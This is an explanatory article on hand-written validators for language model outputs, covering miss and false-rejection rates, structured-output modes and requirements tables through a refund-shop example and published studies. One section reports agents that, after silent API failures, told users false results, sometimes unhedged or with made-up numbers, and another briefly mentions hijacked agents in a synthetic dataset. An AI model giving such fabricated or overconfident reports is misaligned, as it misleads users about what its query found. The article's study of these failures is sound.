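# Measuring what hand-written validators of language model outputs fail to catch

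## What an output validator is and what counts as a miss

An output validator is a program that checks a language model's output before other software uses it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that companies increasingly feed straight into other programs, where it becomes a database entry, a booking or a payment. These programs need particular fields in a particular form, and the model does not always supply them, so developers write rules by hand to check the output. The validator applies these rules to one output at a time and accepts or rejects it. It is deterministic, meaning that the same output, checked against the same data, always gets the same verdict.

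When the validator accepts an output, it passes to the next program. When the validator rejects one, the system can ask the model again, often with the error message attached, fall back on something safer, such as an empty form, or pass the case to a person. Retrying is standard advice, and Google Cloud's developer guide *Structured output* recommends a validator with a retry mechanism to anyone who cannot set the output format in advance.

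A miss is a wrong output that the validator accepts. Each rejection is logged and takes up a little of someone's time, but a miss leaves no trace until a customer complains or an accountant finds it.

### A refund validator and its rules

For example, a shop might handle refund requests by email. A model reads each email, along with any earlier correspondence below it, and writes a refund record with four fields: order number, amount, currency and reason. If the validator accepts the record, the shop pays. The validator's rules check that each field has the right type, the currency is on a list, the amount is above zero and at most the order total, and the order exists.

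Now suppose an €80 parcel arrived late and a support agent promised the customer €20 back, but the model writes a refund record for €80. The validator accepts the record because the order exists, the currency is on the list, and the amount is above zero and no more than the order's €80. A week later the customer asks where the money is, the model writes a second refund record, and the validator accepts that too. No rule checks that the amount matches what the agent promised, or that the shop issues only one refund.

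Both of these are requirements, meaning things the people running the system need from an output, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The specification is the part of the requirements that somebody wrote down for the validator to enforce. Here the specification leaves out some of the requirements, which is probably normal.

Most rules in validators belong to one of six kinds. The example lines below are in the style of the programming language Python.

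| Kind of rule | One line of it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Type | `isinstance(amount, float)` | The amount is a number |
| Permitted values | `currency in {"EUR", "GBP", "USD"}` | The currency is on the list |
| Text pattern | `re.fullmatch("[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{6}", order_number)` | The order number is two capitals and six digits |
| Numeric range | `amount > 0` | The amount is above zero |
| Agreement between fields | `net + tax == total` | The parts of an invoice add up |
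| Lookup in a database | `order_number in orders` | The shop has such an order |

The refund validator uses four of them. It doesn't need a text pattern because it looks up the order number, and no two of its fields have to agree with each other. Its upper limit on the amount combines a range with a lookup, since the limit comes from the order database.

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that drafts checks automatically from the history of a developer's instructions to the model. Some of these checks call a language model, which helps with vague criteria such as whether a note is concise. These model-based checks make their own mistakes and may judge the same output differently on different days. They fall outside the definition of a validator above.

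### What structured-output modes enforce

The large model vendors now offer to enforce some of these rules while the model generates its output. The developer's request includes a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values the output must have. Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, which describes data in JSON, a text format of named fields and their values.

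These modes use constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema and masks the rest. With the currency list above, the model can fill the currency field only with EUR, GBP or USD. This prevents it from writing "euros", but it can still write USD for an order in euros.

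Vendors differ in how much of a schema their software enforces. The following table draws on developer guides from OpenAI (*Structured Outputs*), Google (*Structured outputs*) and Anthropic (*Structured outputs*), as they stood between August and October 2026.

| Kind of rule | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted values | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from capitalisation |
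| Text pattern | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Not listed | Simple patterns only |
| Numeric range | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Inclusive limits only | No |

(Fine-tuned models are ones that a customer has trained further on its own data.)

Google's limits are inclusive, so a minimum of 0 allows a refund of zero, and the shop would have to write 0.01 instead. Anthropic's service returns an error if a schema contains a numeric range, so most of its helper libraries remove the range and add it to the field's description, where the model can read it. Some of these libraries then check the finished response against the original schema, and at least one does not. The same line in a developer's schema can therefore be a hard limit, a check after the fact or only a hint, depending on the vendor and the library. The three companies are not unusual in this. *Structured outputs*, a guide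 from the data-platform company Databricks, lists text patterns as unsupported and warns that the service does not enforce limits on length or size. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) leaves vendors' modes out of its experiments partly because their strictness varies by vendor and version.

Structured output modes don't always enforce even the rules they support. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that the output may not fit the schema if the model refuses a request on safety grounds or reaches its length limit partway through a record.

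In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six such systems, four open-source and two commercial (OpenAI's and Google's), on about 10,000 schemas from real software. They recorded the share of schemas each system accepted and, of those, the share for which the model's output complied. On a set of large schemas from GitHub, OpenAI's system accepted only 9%, and every output complied. XGrammar, an open-source system, accepted 69%, but the output complied for only 41% of those. The comparison is not quite fair, because the open-source systems ran with a very small model and a time-out counted as a failure. Still, a developer may never notice that a system enforces only part of a schema it accepted, whereas a rejection is obvious at once.

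Geng and colleagues call a system under-constrained if it permits outputs that the schema forbids, and over-constrained if it blocks outputs that the schema allows. To check for both, they used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid examples, and fed each example to the four open-source systems token by token. XGrammar accepted at least one invalid example in 38 of the 43 test categories, while another system, Guidance, did so in one category.

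Those results date from software of late 2024, and OpenAI at least has since added support for patterns and ranges, but the problem remains. *DConstrain* (2026) took 305 schemas that its own system had rejected and searched for outputs that XGrammar would wrongly permit. It found such outputs for 124 of the schemas. Because these schemas were chosen for being troublesome, the result is not an estimate of how often XGrammar fails in general, but it shows that the gaps exist and that a search can find them.

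Of the six kinds of rule, these modes mostly cannot enforce relationships between fields and cannot enforce lookups at all. According to JSON Schema's introduction, a schema cannot contain arbitrary code, so it cannot express certain relationships between fields, and sufficiently complex data will probably need a second phase of validation. A schema can express simple conditions, such as requiring one field when another is present, but none of the six systems in *JSONSchemaBench* supported them. Lookups are impossible because the draft standard, *JSON Schema* (2026) from the IETF, the engineering body that publishes many of the internet's standards, forbids a schema's rules to depend on anything besides the schema and the input.

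For the refund validator, any of the three vendors can enforce the types and the currency list while the model writes, and two of them can also enforce that the amount is above zero. The checks on the order's existence and its total must always run afterwards. Running the other rules again at that point seems sensible, because it takes almost no time and catches any violations that an under-constrained system has let through.

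None of this ensures that the values are correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models, and all of them scored above 84% on its measure of valid JSON, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Google tells developers to "always validate values in your application". OpenAI warns in its guide that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it, and may make up the contents. The shop could therefore end up with a refund record for a customer who wrote only to praise the delivery driver.

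### The full table and its four rates

Suppose the shop's model has written 10,000 records and somebody has inspected every one, including those the validator rejected. In practice, the shop would know only the bottom row of the resulting table and would have to estimate the rest by inspecting samples.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,016 | 80 | 9,096 |
| Wrong | 184 | 720 | 904 |
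| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The table counts outputs, so an email that took three attempts contributes three. The 184 wrong and accepted outputs are the misses. The 80 correct and rejected ones are false rejections. Four rates follow:

- Coverage is the share of wrong outputs that the validator rejects: 720 / 904, or about 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts: 184 / 904, or about 20%. It is one minus coverage.
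- The residual error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong: 184 / 9,200, or 2%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the validator rejects: 80 / 9,096, or about 0.9%.

The figures of 2% and 20% describe the same validator and the same 184 records, but they have different denominators. The shop's accountants care about the residual error rate (2%), which divides the misses by everything the shop paid out on. The author of the rules needs to know the miss rate (20%), which divides the misses by everything the validator should have stopped. A supplier who advertises "98% of accepted outputs are correct" and a critic who complains that "one error in five gets through" may both be right.

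The two are linked through the quality of the model. Write e for the share of all outputs that are wrong, m for the miss rate and f for the false rejection rate. Then

residual error rate = e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)(1 − f))

With e at 9.04%, as in the table, the formula gives 2%. If the shop moved to a cheaper model that got 30% of records wrong, and m and f didn't change, the residual error rate would be about 8%. With a model that got 1% wrong, it would be about 0.2%. So a low residual error rate may be due to the model's accuracy rather than the validator. Accepting every record would have given the shop a rate of 9%, and the rules reduced that to 2%.

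Assuming that m stays constant is a strong assumption, because the miss rate depends on which errors the model makes. Suppose that 400 of the 720 rejected records had a wrong type or an unlisted currency, and the shop switches on a structured-output mode that prevents both, without changing the validator. If all 400 become correct records, the misses are still 184, but out of 504 wrong outputs instead of 904, so the miss rate rises from 20% to 37% while the residual error rate falls slightly to 1.9%. Alternatively, the model might pick a currency at random because it can no longer write "unknown" in the currency field, so that all 400 become well-formed but wrong records that pass. The misses would then rise to 584, the miss rate to 65% and the residual error rate to 6%.

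There is little evidence on which case is closer to the truth. *ExtractBench* (2026) suggests how the worse one could arise. Without enforcement, a model that has trouble with a field can skip it or leave it empty, whereas constrained decoding makes the model fill in the whole structure. *The Structured Output Benchmark* compared three models with and without enforcement on 115 items. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 86% to 96%, but the share of correct values only from 24% to 27%, so most of the values in the newly valid outputs were probably wrong. For GPT-5.4, oddly, the share of valid outputs fell with enforcement.

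Research papers use "false positive" in two opposite senses. In work on error detection, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is a correct output that the check flags. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) uses the phrase this way. In papers on verifiers, which are programs that grade a model's answers, a positive is a pass, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the program accepts. The shop's 184 misses are therefore false negatives in the first sense and false positives in the second, and its 80 false rejections are the reverse. The terms "miss" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity. "Coverage" also has two meanings. Shankar and colleagues use it for the bad outputs that a set of checks catches, as above, while Geng and colleagues use it for the share of schemas that a system can handle.

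### Validators and benchmark verifiers

A validator in production has no correct answer to compare the model's output with. If the shop already had the correct refund record for each email, it would not need the model. The validator can therefore check only whether the record could be correct.

A benchmark verifier has an easier task because it grades a model's work in a test or in training, where there is usually a known right answer or end state to compare against. For example, the checker in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models call software tools, compares the model's call with the expected function and arguments. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results on this test with and without an enforced schema. The Llama and Mistral models produced valid calls every time even without the schema, and enforcing it changed the share of their calls that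 matched the expected one by 0.0 percentage points. A validator that checked only the format would have accepted all of these calls, whether or not they matched the expected one.

A verifier can make mistakes even when it has the expected answer. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, a strict text comparison marked 23 outputs as wrong. Ten of them were correct and differed from the expected answer only in details such as a missing full stop after "Inc". A more tolerant comparison removed these false rejections, but tolerance can also let a wrong answer pass.

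Much of the published evidence on misses concerns benchmark verifiers, because benchmarks are public and come with answers, while a company's refund records are private and do not. The evidence is still useful, but a miss rate from a benchmark does not carry over to the shop. A benchmark verifier has the correct answers, which the shop's validator lacks, so it should miss fewer errors. But training rewards a model for whatever the verifier accepts, which can push the model towards errors the verifier misses. A refund model in ordinary service does not face this pressure.

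## Listing the requirements the rules leave out

The shop can find some of its misses without inspecting a single record, by comparing the validator's rules with everything it needs from a refund. Somebody writes each requirement in a row of a table and marks it in one of four ways:

- Encoded: a rule rejects every output that violates the requirement.
- Encoded in part: there is a rule for it, but some violations get past.
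- Stated only in prose: the requirement appears in the instructions to the model, a policy or a manual, but no rule enforces it.
- Unstated: nobody had written it down before making the table.

A check on a field's type doesn't count as encoding, since nearly every field has one.

Suppose the shop's instructions tell the model to refund whatever the support agent promised and to give a reason, "e.g. late delivery". The shop's published terms allow refunds for 30 days after delivery. The table might look like this.

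| Requirement | Status | What the validator checks now | Rule to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order exists | Encoded | Order number is in the database | None |
| The amount is above zero and at most the order total | Encoded | Both limits | None |
| The refund is in the order's currency | Encoded in part | Currency is on the list | Compare with the order's currency |
| The order is the one the customer means | Encoded in part | Order exists | Compare the sender's address with the order's |
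| The reason is one the accountants have a code for | Stated only in prose | Nothing | List the permitted reasons |
| The request came within 30 days of delivery | Stated only in prose | Nothing | Look up the delivery date |
| The amount is what the agent promised | Stated only in prose | Nothing | See below |
| The shop pays each refund once | Unstated | Nothing | Look up earlier refunds |
| The customer asked for a refund at all | Unstated | Nothing | None obvious |

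Every row not marked "encoded" describes wrong records that the validator accepts. A line or two of code, using data the shop already has, would narrow or close five of these seven gaps. The rule on repeat refunds takes a little thought. Capping total refunds at the order total would have stopped the second €80 refund, but not a second refund of €20. Rejecting every second refund would stop both, but it would also block a valid claim from a customer who received two broken items in one parcel. The shop would probably have a person review second refunds.

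The promised amount is harder to check because the promise is somewhere in the emails. The validator could require the amount to appear there as a figure. That would catch the €80 unless the emails also quote the order total, but it would wrongly reject a record where the agent had offered "a quarter off". It might be better to have agents enter their promises in the order database, where the validator could look them up.

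### Mistakes in marking the rows

It is easy to decide too early that no program can check a requirement. The project behind *Bounded Loops* (2026), which concerns software for running AI agents, had a category for such requirements, and all four entries turned out to be checkable. In each case, somebody had judged from the wording that a program would need to know an author's intent, and had not tried to write the check. The project now accepts an entry only after someone has tried and failed to write one. Even when a check exists, though, it may rarely apply. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that executable checks exist in every field it studied but cover few items outside code and mathematics. For instance, most press releases contain no figure that a company filing could confirm.

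It is also easy to mark a row as encoded when it is not. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that at least one formal rule represents each written requirement. The refund validator would pass this check for currency because its currency list is a formal rule, even though the list covers only part of that row. A row's status can also change while the system runs. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant in which a language model turns the written policy into rules at the start of each conversation. If the software cannot validate the details of the action a rule requires, the rule becomes only advisory.

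Some requirements stay in prose on purpose. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) collected the rules that software projects set for contributors. It turned all 823 mandatory rules into checking programs but deliberately wrote none for 166 rules labeled "should". *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) keeps a requirement in the prompt while it is too vague to encode, then moves it into code once enough counterexamples have made it precise.

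Turning written policies into rules now costs little. In *ActPlane* (2026), a coding agent translated 607 written policies into enforceable rules in 34 minutes, for under three cents each. But generated rules can be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by language models, and those by GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of 1,566 correct cases. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted rules from customer-service policies and people corrected them by hand. Two of the 45 finished rules are stricter than the policy. Such a rule is worth noting in the table because it can cause false rejections.

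### How often constraints exist only in prose

One of the policies *LEANGUARD* draws on comes from an airline scenario in a public benchmark for customer-service agents. The policy document warns twice that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out. An agent that overlooks the warning can cancel a ticket it should not, and the interface will report success.

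Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, measured how common this is in web APIs, which programs use to send requests to other companies' services. When an AI agent uses such a service, the request is the model's output, and a validator can check it against the service's published schema.

They first audited 2,501 public interface descriptions containing 721,320 parameters (individual fields of a request). Only 15.2% of the parameters had any machine-checkable constraint (a list of permitted values, a pattern or format, or a numeric limit). 40.1% of the descriptions included at least one constraint in prose that was missing from the schema.

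The first figure overstates the problem, because many parameters, such as a search phrase, need no constraint. The second counts a document if it has even one gap, and the average document has almost 300 parameters. The audit found lists, formats and limits stated only in prose for at most 2.4% of parameters, though its text search was deliberately conservative. In a smaller set of 469 commercial services, the share was up to 9.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that software generated many of the public descriptions from source code and copied the lists of values too, whereas people writing descriptions by hand tend to put the list in a sentence. If so, the higher figure is probably the better guide to hand-written validators.

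They sent malformed requests to live services to see what happens when a request breaks a constraint. One of these services searches for people by seniority and company size. All four calls below reported success.

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service writes its size range with a comma. It ignored the version with a hyphen and returned people from companies of every size. Nobody could tell this from the third response alone, so Li and colleagues compare three calls for each parameter. One leaves the parameter out, one gives it a valid value, and one gives it a plausible wrong value, such as a synonym or a different format. They then compare the number of results and the first five entries:

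- If the service rejects the wrong value, that is an honest error.
- If the wrong value gives the same results as the valid one, the service understood it and nothing has failed.
- If the wrong value gives no results and the valid one gives some, the call has failed silently, as with `vice_president`.
- If the wrong value gives the same results as leaving the parameter out, the service has silently dropped it, as with `51-200`.
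- If the results differ from both, the service has silently read the value as something else.

The comparison works only if the valid value changes the results. That ruled out 42 of the 135 parameters. The service rejected the supposedly valid value for another 22, which left 71. The service may always ignore some of the 42, so the method probably undercounts silent failures. Li and colleagues also made each baseline call twice and discarded 37 results from five services whose answers changed between calls.

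That left 219 tests across 27 vendors. Excluding calls that the service interpreted correctly anyway, breaking a machine-checkable constraint produced an explicit error in all 111 cases, while breaking a prose-only constraint failed silently in 44 of 61. All the calls went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services under one format and validates each request against the schema before passing it on. Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, so that result mostly confirms that a validator enforces the rules it has. The prose-only result is more informative because it shows that vendors usually don't catch violations of rules that the schema omits.

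The authors disclose that they work for Monid, which validates against schemas, so their advice to put constraints in schemas suits the company. But the audit of public documents doesn't depend on Monid, and they have released a record of every call.

### What the agents told users

Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models ordinary tasks, such as finding information security staff at US companies. The service's department parameter accepts eighteen terms, but its description reads only "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." All 88 of the models' attempts to use it failed silently. For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed more of the accepted terms, 9 of 178 attempts failed silently. When the researchers listed the department terms in the schema as permitted values, none of 89 attempts failed silently.

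In another 192 runs, each agent saw the service's reply, could try again, and then answered the user. Of these, 94 ended with zero results. The agent tried another value in 11 of the 94, but these retries all failed because the accepted term for information security was `it` and the agents tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec". In 41% of the 94 cases, the agent told the user something false, such as "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 28% it did so without hedging, and in 12% it made up a number. Most answers included some caution, but a user who is told that the database may be incomplete still doesn't learn that the query was wrong.

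The 88 of 88 result comes from one parameter of one vendor. With two other vendors, 355 calls produced no empty results of this kind. One of these vendors expected language codes without listing them, but the models correctly guessed `en` and `fr`.

The 0 of 89 result also doesn't rule out accepted terms that are wrong for the task. One task was to find engineers, but the accepted terms that Li and colleagues recovered include none for engineering. A model that keeps to the list must therefore pick a nearby term, perhaps `it` or `product`, and the three-call comparison cannot detect the error. Li and colleagues did find this kind of error in a car search whose description read "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts and got plausible but wrong results, although the service also accepts `cpo`. Putting the full list in the schema fixed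 this error too, because the list included `cpo`.

The shop's instruction to give a reason, "e.g. late delivery", has the same form as the department description. A list of permitted reasons would stop the model from inventing its own, but the list should include an option like "other, send to a person". Otherwise the model assigns an unusual complaint the closest listed reason, and the validator accepts the record.

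### An unlisted field in argument graphs

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, offer similar evidence about a validator of structured records. An argument graph breaks a text into statements and shows which ones support or attack others. They used 112 short texts that people had already graphed, with 576 statements and 385 arguments in total. Their validator checks required fields, permitted values, identifiers and links, looks for circular support, and confirms that each statement's text occurs in the source.

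In the first experiment, they planted one defect at a time in the correct graphs, which gave 404 mutants. They ran the validator and a model reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, three times on each mutant and each original.

| | Validator | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field (111 mutants) | 100% | 96% |
| Duplicate identifier (111) | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a missing item (112) | 100% | 100% |
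| Circular support (70) | 100% | 97% |
| Objections to the 112 correct graphs | 0 | 11 |
| Median time per check | About 1 ms | 2,758 ms |

The reviewer's percentages count a defect as found if at least one of the three runs flagged it, and its verdict changed between identical calls on 6.2% of the correct graphs. The validator is clearly the better tool for the planted defects. But its 100% detection rate is true by construction, as Bąba and Chudziak say, because they planted only defects that the rules cover. The experiment therefore tests only the rows of the requirements table that are encoded as rules.

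In the second experiment, the same model filled in further details of each graph, and the validator checked them. The schema listed the permitted values for three of the fields, and the model never used a value outside these lists. The fourth field names the argument's scheme, meaning its general pattern, such as an appeal to expert opinion. The schema allowed any text there, with an informal instruction to use an established catalogue of schemes. The model wrote labels that are not in the catalogue for 27 arguments, in 24 of the 112 graphs. One of them, `undercutter_argument`, comes from a different system, where it refers to a way of attacking an argument. The validator had no list to check these labels against, and the reviewer had no criterion for them.

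This count covers only labels that don't exist. Nobody measured how often the model chose a real scheme that didn't fit the argument, so the total number of wrong schemes is probably higher. A list of permitted values would not catch those additional errors. The study also covers only one collection of texts, one schema and one model. Still, the schema's writers knew about this requirement and had put it in the instructions, so going through the fields with a table would have revealed the missing rule before the model wrote anything.

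### Drafting rows from prompts, examples and code

SPADE works from a developer's past edits to a prompt because somebody who adds "not exceeding 100 words" has probably just seen outputs that were too long. Shankar and colleagues had GPT-4 draft candidate checks for each edit, often more than 50 for a handful of edits, and the system must then choose among them. It uses outputs that a person has labelled good or bad, about 75 per task, and looks for the smallest set of checks F for which

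coverage(F) ≥ α and false rejection rate(F) ≤ τ

The experiments covered nine tasks, with α set to 0.6 and τ to 0.25. The chosen checks therefore had to catch at least 60% of the known bad outputs and reject at most 25% of the good ones.

The second limit has to apply to the whole set, because an output fails if any one check fails. In an outfit-suggestion task, 67 candidate checks each stayed within the 25% limit, but together they rejected 88% of the good outputs. Even if 67 independent checks each rejected only 3% of good outputs, together they would reject 1 − 0.97⁶⁷, or 87%. SPADE kept three of the 67 candidates, which caught 60% of the bad outputs and rejected about 24% of the good ones. Turning a long requirements table into rules is likely to have the same effect, though probably a milder one if most rules are plain lookups.

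Selecting checks by the errors they catch in a sample can discard useful checks for errors the sample doesn't contain. In a task that involved writing welcome emails, one check caught all 55 known bad emails, so SPADE dropped eleven others that might have caught different errors. Shankar and colleagues therefore added a version that keeps any acceptable check unless another one makes it redundant. Similarly, the shop's validator should keep a rule against refunds in the wrong currency even if no such refund has turned up yet.

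In later work, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) took requirements from finished prompts. For *PROMPTEVALS*, they had GPT-4o draw up 12,623 criteria for 2,087 prompts that developers had shared. The first pass missed an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt that were present in the text, and a second pass found nearly all of them. A third pass removed criteria that were wrong, redundant or hard to validate. Removing the hard-to-validate criteria makes sense for a list of checks, but a requirements table should keep them, because those are where the validator is likely to miss errors.

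Other requirements are hidden in the programs that use the data. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes a booking system in which a program emails a discount to every customer with a completed booking. The program crashes if a completed booking has no email address, but a tool that derived its checks from sample data did not find this link between the two fields. The paper's system has a language model read the program, list the program's assumptions about the data and write the checks. On 60 such programs, it beat existing tools by more than 26 points on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of problems caught with the share of alarms that were right. The shop could read its payment program in the same way, and might find that each reason needs an accounting code.

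In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three tasks from existing prompts, brainstorming about what could go wrong, and errors in actual outputs. They then tested what happens when a prompt leaves some of these requirements out. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. So many requirements may stay unstated because nobody notices them while the model gets them right. For requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather, the model reached that rate in only 22.9% of cases.

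The good behaviour was also fragile. When a newer version replaced a model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Putting every requirement in the prompt did not help either. GPT-4o met requirements 85.0% of the time when the prompt contained 19 of them, whereas models met them 98.7% of the time when given one at a time. These are old models and the percentages have surely changed, but a supplier can still change a model's behaviour with an update. The table should therefore include requirements that the model already meets, and it is worth writing rules for them where that is easy.

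### Requirements nobody thought of

A table of requirements contains only what somebody thought of, and people often don't know what they require until they see an output that lacks it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) adapted SPADE so that people grade outputs while a model drafts the checks, and tried it with nine practitioners. The outputs were names of people, companies and the like, extracted from tweets. As they graded, several participants wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. Some also changed their existing criteria. Two began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs decided it was enough for most of them to be. The researchers call this criteria drift.

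Grading also exposed a row that only appeared to be encoded. All the participants wanted no hashtags in the output, and at least two got the same check, which looked for the # character. One of them only wanted the symbol removed, so that #Nike became Nike, and the check was right for that person. The other wanted names from hashtags left out altogether, but the check couldn't catch a name that remained without the symbol. Their written requirements seemed the same, and the difference emerged only when they graded examples.

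Nine people doing one short task are too small a sample to show how many requirements a table typically lacks. Audits of deployed systems have missed whole categories of failure, and people disagree about whether a rule nobody thought to write counts as an error in the specification. Either way, the shop should revisit its table whenever somebody reads a batch of records. Rejected records are a convenient place to start because they are already in the log.

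## Reading rejections and retries

The rejection log doesn't include wrong records that the validator accepted. The shop's log would have the same 800 entries whether the validator had missed 18 wrong records or 1,800.

The log also leaves out some errors in the records it contains, because many validators stop at the first broken rule. Suppose the model writes a refund of 80 "euros" where the agent promised €20. The log shows only the currency error, the model corrects that on the second attempt, and the validator accepts a refund of €80. Anyone who reads rejected records to find missing requirements should therefore compare the whole record with the email, not just the field in the error message. Some records are in the log only because a rule is too strict.

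### What 1,126 rejections contained

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, by the independent researcher Amit Verma, examines a log of rejections and retries. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions from two public collections, one on company finances. Each answer took three steps (identify the entities, gather facts, answer), and each step had its own schema, included in the prompt. Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, validated the output. After a failure, the model received the error message and could retry up to three times.

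The validator rejected 1,126 of 3,997 attempts, or 28.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 878 of these rejections, and without that model the rate falls to 9.3%.

| Reason for the rejection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting wrapper around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit | 263 | 23.4% |
| Text pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Model returned the schema instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
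| Value not on the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Otherwise unreadable as JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

The wrapper is a Markdown code fence, three backticks before and after the JSON, which chat programs display as a box of code. The prompt included an instruction not to add one. Pydantic cannot read the fenced text as JSON, so it reports a parse error and checks nothing else. Verma removed the fences from the 681 stored outputs and validated them again, and 48.0% passed. The other 354 broke another rule, nearly always a length limit, so the true number of length violations was at least 590 instead of 263.

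The models received the same incomplete errors. Of the 1,101 retry messages, 354 reported only a parse error, although the JSON inside the fence also violated the schema. Haiku fenced all 475 of its first attempts. It eventually passed 451 of these steps but ran out of retries on the other 24, each time because of a length limit. In all 24, the first attempt had already exceeded the limit on the same field, but in 23 of them the model received the length error only once before its attempts ran out.

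Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, but did not test whether this helps. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) describes a more thorough design for medical records, in which the retry message names every violated field and the constraint it broke.

Violations of rules that run late can also be missing from the log. Pydantic checks agreement between fields only after each field has passed on its own, and 1,122 of the 1,126 rejected attempts failed before that check. The log contains no violations of the four agreement rules, but some of those 1,122 outputs may well have broken one.

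Verma wrote a program that assigned each failure to a category, then tested it by labelling 100 failures by hand without seeing the program's answers. The two agreed on only 69. In an earlier round, when Verma could see the program's label, they had agreed on 140 of 144. The program had applied its definitions correctly in all 31 disagreements, 18 of which were length violations that Verma could not confirm by eye. The weak agreement therefore casts little doubt on the table, although the only labeller was also the program's author. These results suggest that someone reading the shop's log should judge each record before looking at the validator's reason, and leave any counting to a program.

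Verma did not judge whether the outputs' content was correct, so the study gives no miss rate. Any number of the 2,871 outputs that the validator accepted could contain false statements.

### Rejections caused by the rule

In Verma's study, 18 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures came from length limits. Eight notes had between 251 and 315 characters against a limit of 250, nine answers had between 417 and 500 against a limit of 400, and one fact had 480 against a limit of 400. Verma revalidated all 178 stored outputs from that run with limits of 1,000, 1,200 and 800. All 18 passed, the other ten failures remained, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. Because the outputs were identical, only the limits can explain the difference. A new run with looser limits would be weaker evidence, because the model might write shorter text by chance.

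Whether the 18 were false rejections depends on where the limits came from. A note of 251 characters is wrong if the database column holds only 250, but if somebody chose 250 because it is a round number, the note is probably fine and the rule needs changing. The study also required every identifier to start with a letter. For an entity named after a street address, one model wrote `888_7th_avenue`, which is faithful to the name but breaks the rule.

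A quick way to find such rules is to group the rejections by rule and by type of request. *AgentDrift* (2026) describes a validator that filtered 15,900 synthetic records of AI agents performing tasks, some of them hijacked by malicious instructions. It rejected 3,364 records, of which 2,160 came from one scenario, a hijacked banking agent. In over 1,600 of these, the agent had called one of two email tools that were not on the permitted list. The model may have made a mistake, or the list may have been too short, since somebody who hijacks a banking agent might well want it to send emails. A person has to decide which, but can do so once for each tool rather than for each record.

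Some rejections have nothing to do with the model. For example, if the shop's order database is down, every order number fails the lookup. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026), an industrial report on building data pipelines with AI agents, describes a system that sorts every validator message before attempting repairs. If the validator failed, the system runs it again. It sets aside known false alarms and messages about things missing from the test environment, and sends only the remaining errors back for correction. It allows at most five rounds and stops early if the set of errors no longer shrinks.

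A program can also repair rejected outputs. Removing a code fence is harmless because the content stays the same and the validator can check it again. Guessing the intended output is riskier. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) describes a program that turns a model's output into an electronic circuit. The program corrects `rezistor` to `resistor`, but it rejects an unsupported relay rather than replacing it with a switch. If it substituted the switch, the simulation would run without errors on a circuit the user had not asked for, and the failure would go undetected.

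### Counting false rejections

To estimate how many rejections are false, the shop can have someone compare a random sample of rejected records with their emails. If 10 out of 100 are correct, then about 80 of the 800 rejections are false, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from 45 to 140. Those 80 records make up 10% of the rejections but, as in the full table, only about 0.9% of the correct records.

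The percentage of rejections that are mistaken and the percentage of correct outputs that are rejected are closer when a system makes more mistakes. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a verifier for retail customer-service agents, tested on 229 episodes with known outcomes. It rejected 99 episodes, of which 16 were correct, or 16% of the rejections and 17% of the 92 correct episodes. It also failed to reject 54 of the 137 wrong episodes, which reading the 99 rejections would not have revealed.

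A simple random sample of rejections will mostly come from whichever rule fires most often, so it is better to draw some from every rule. False rejections also tend to cluster. In *VerifierBench*, where language models wrote the checking programs, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every case they were given, right or wrong. Somebody would soon notice a hand-written rule that rejected everything, but a rule that rejects every order from one country could go unnoticed for much longer.

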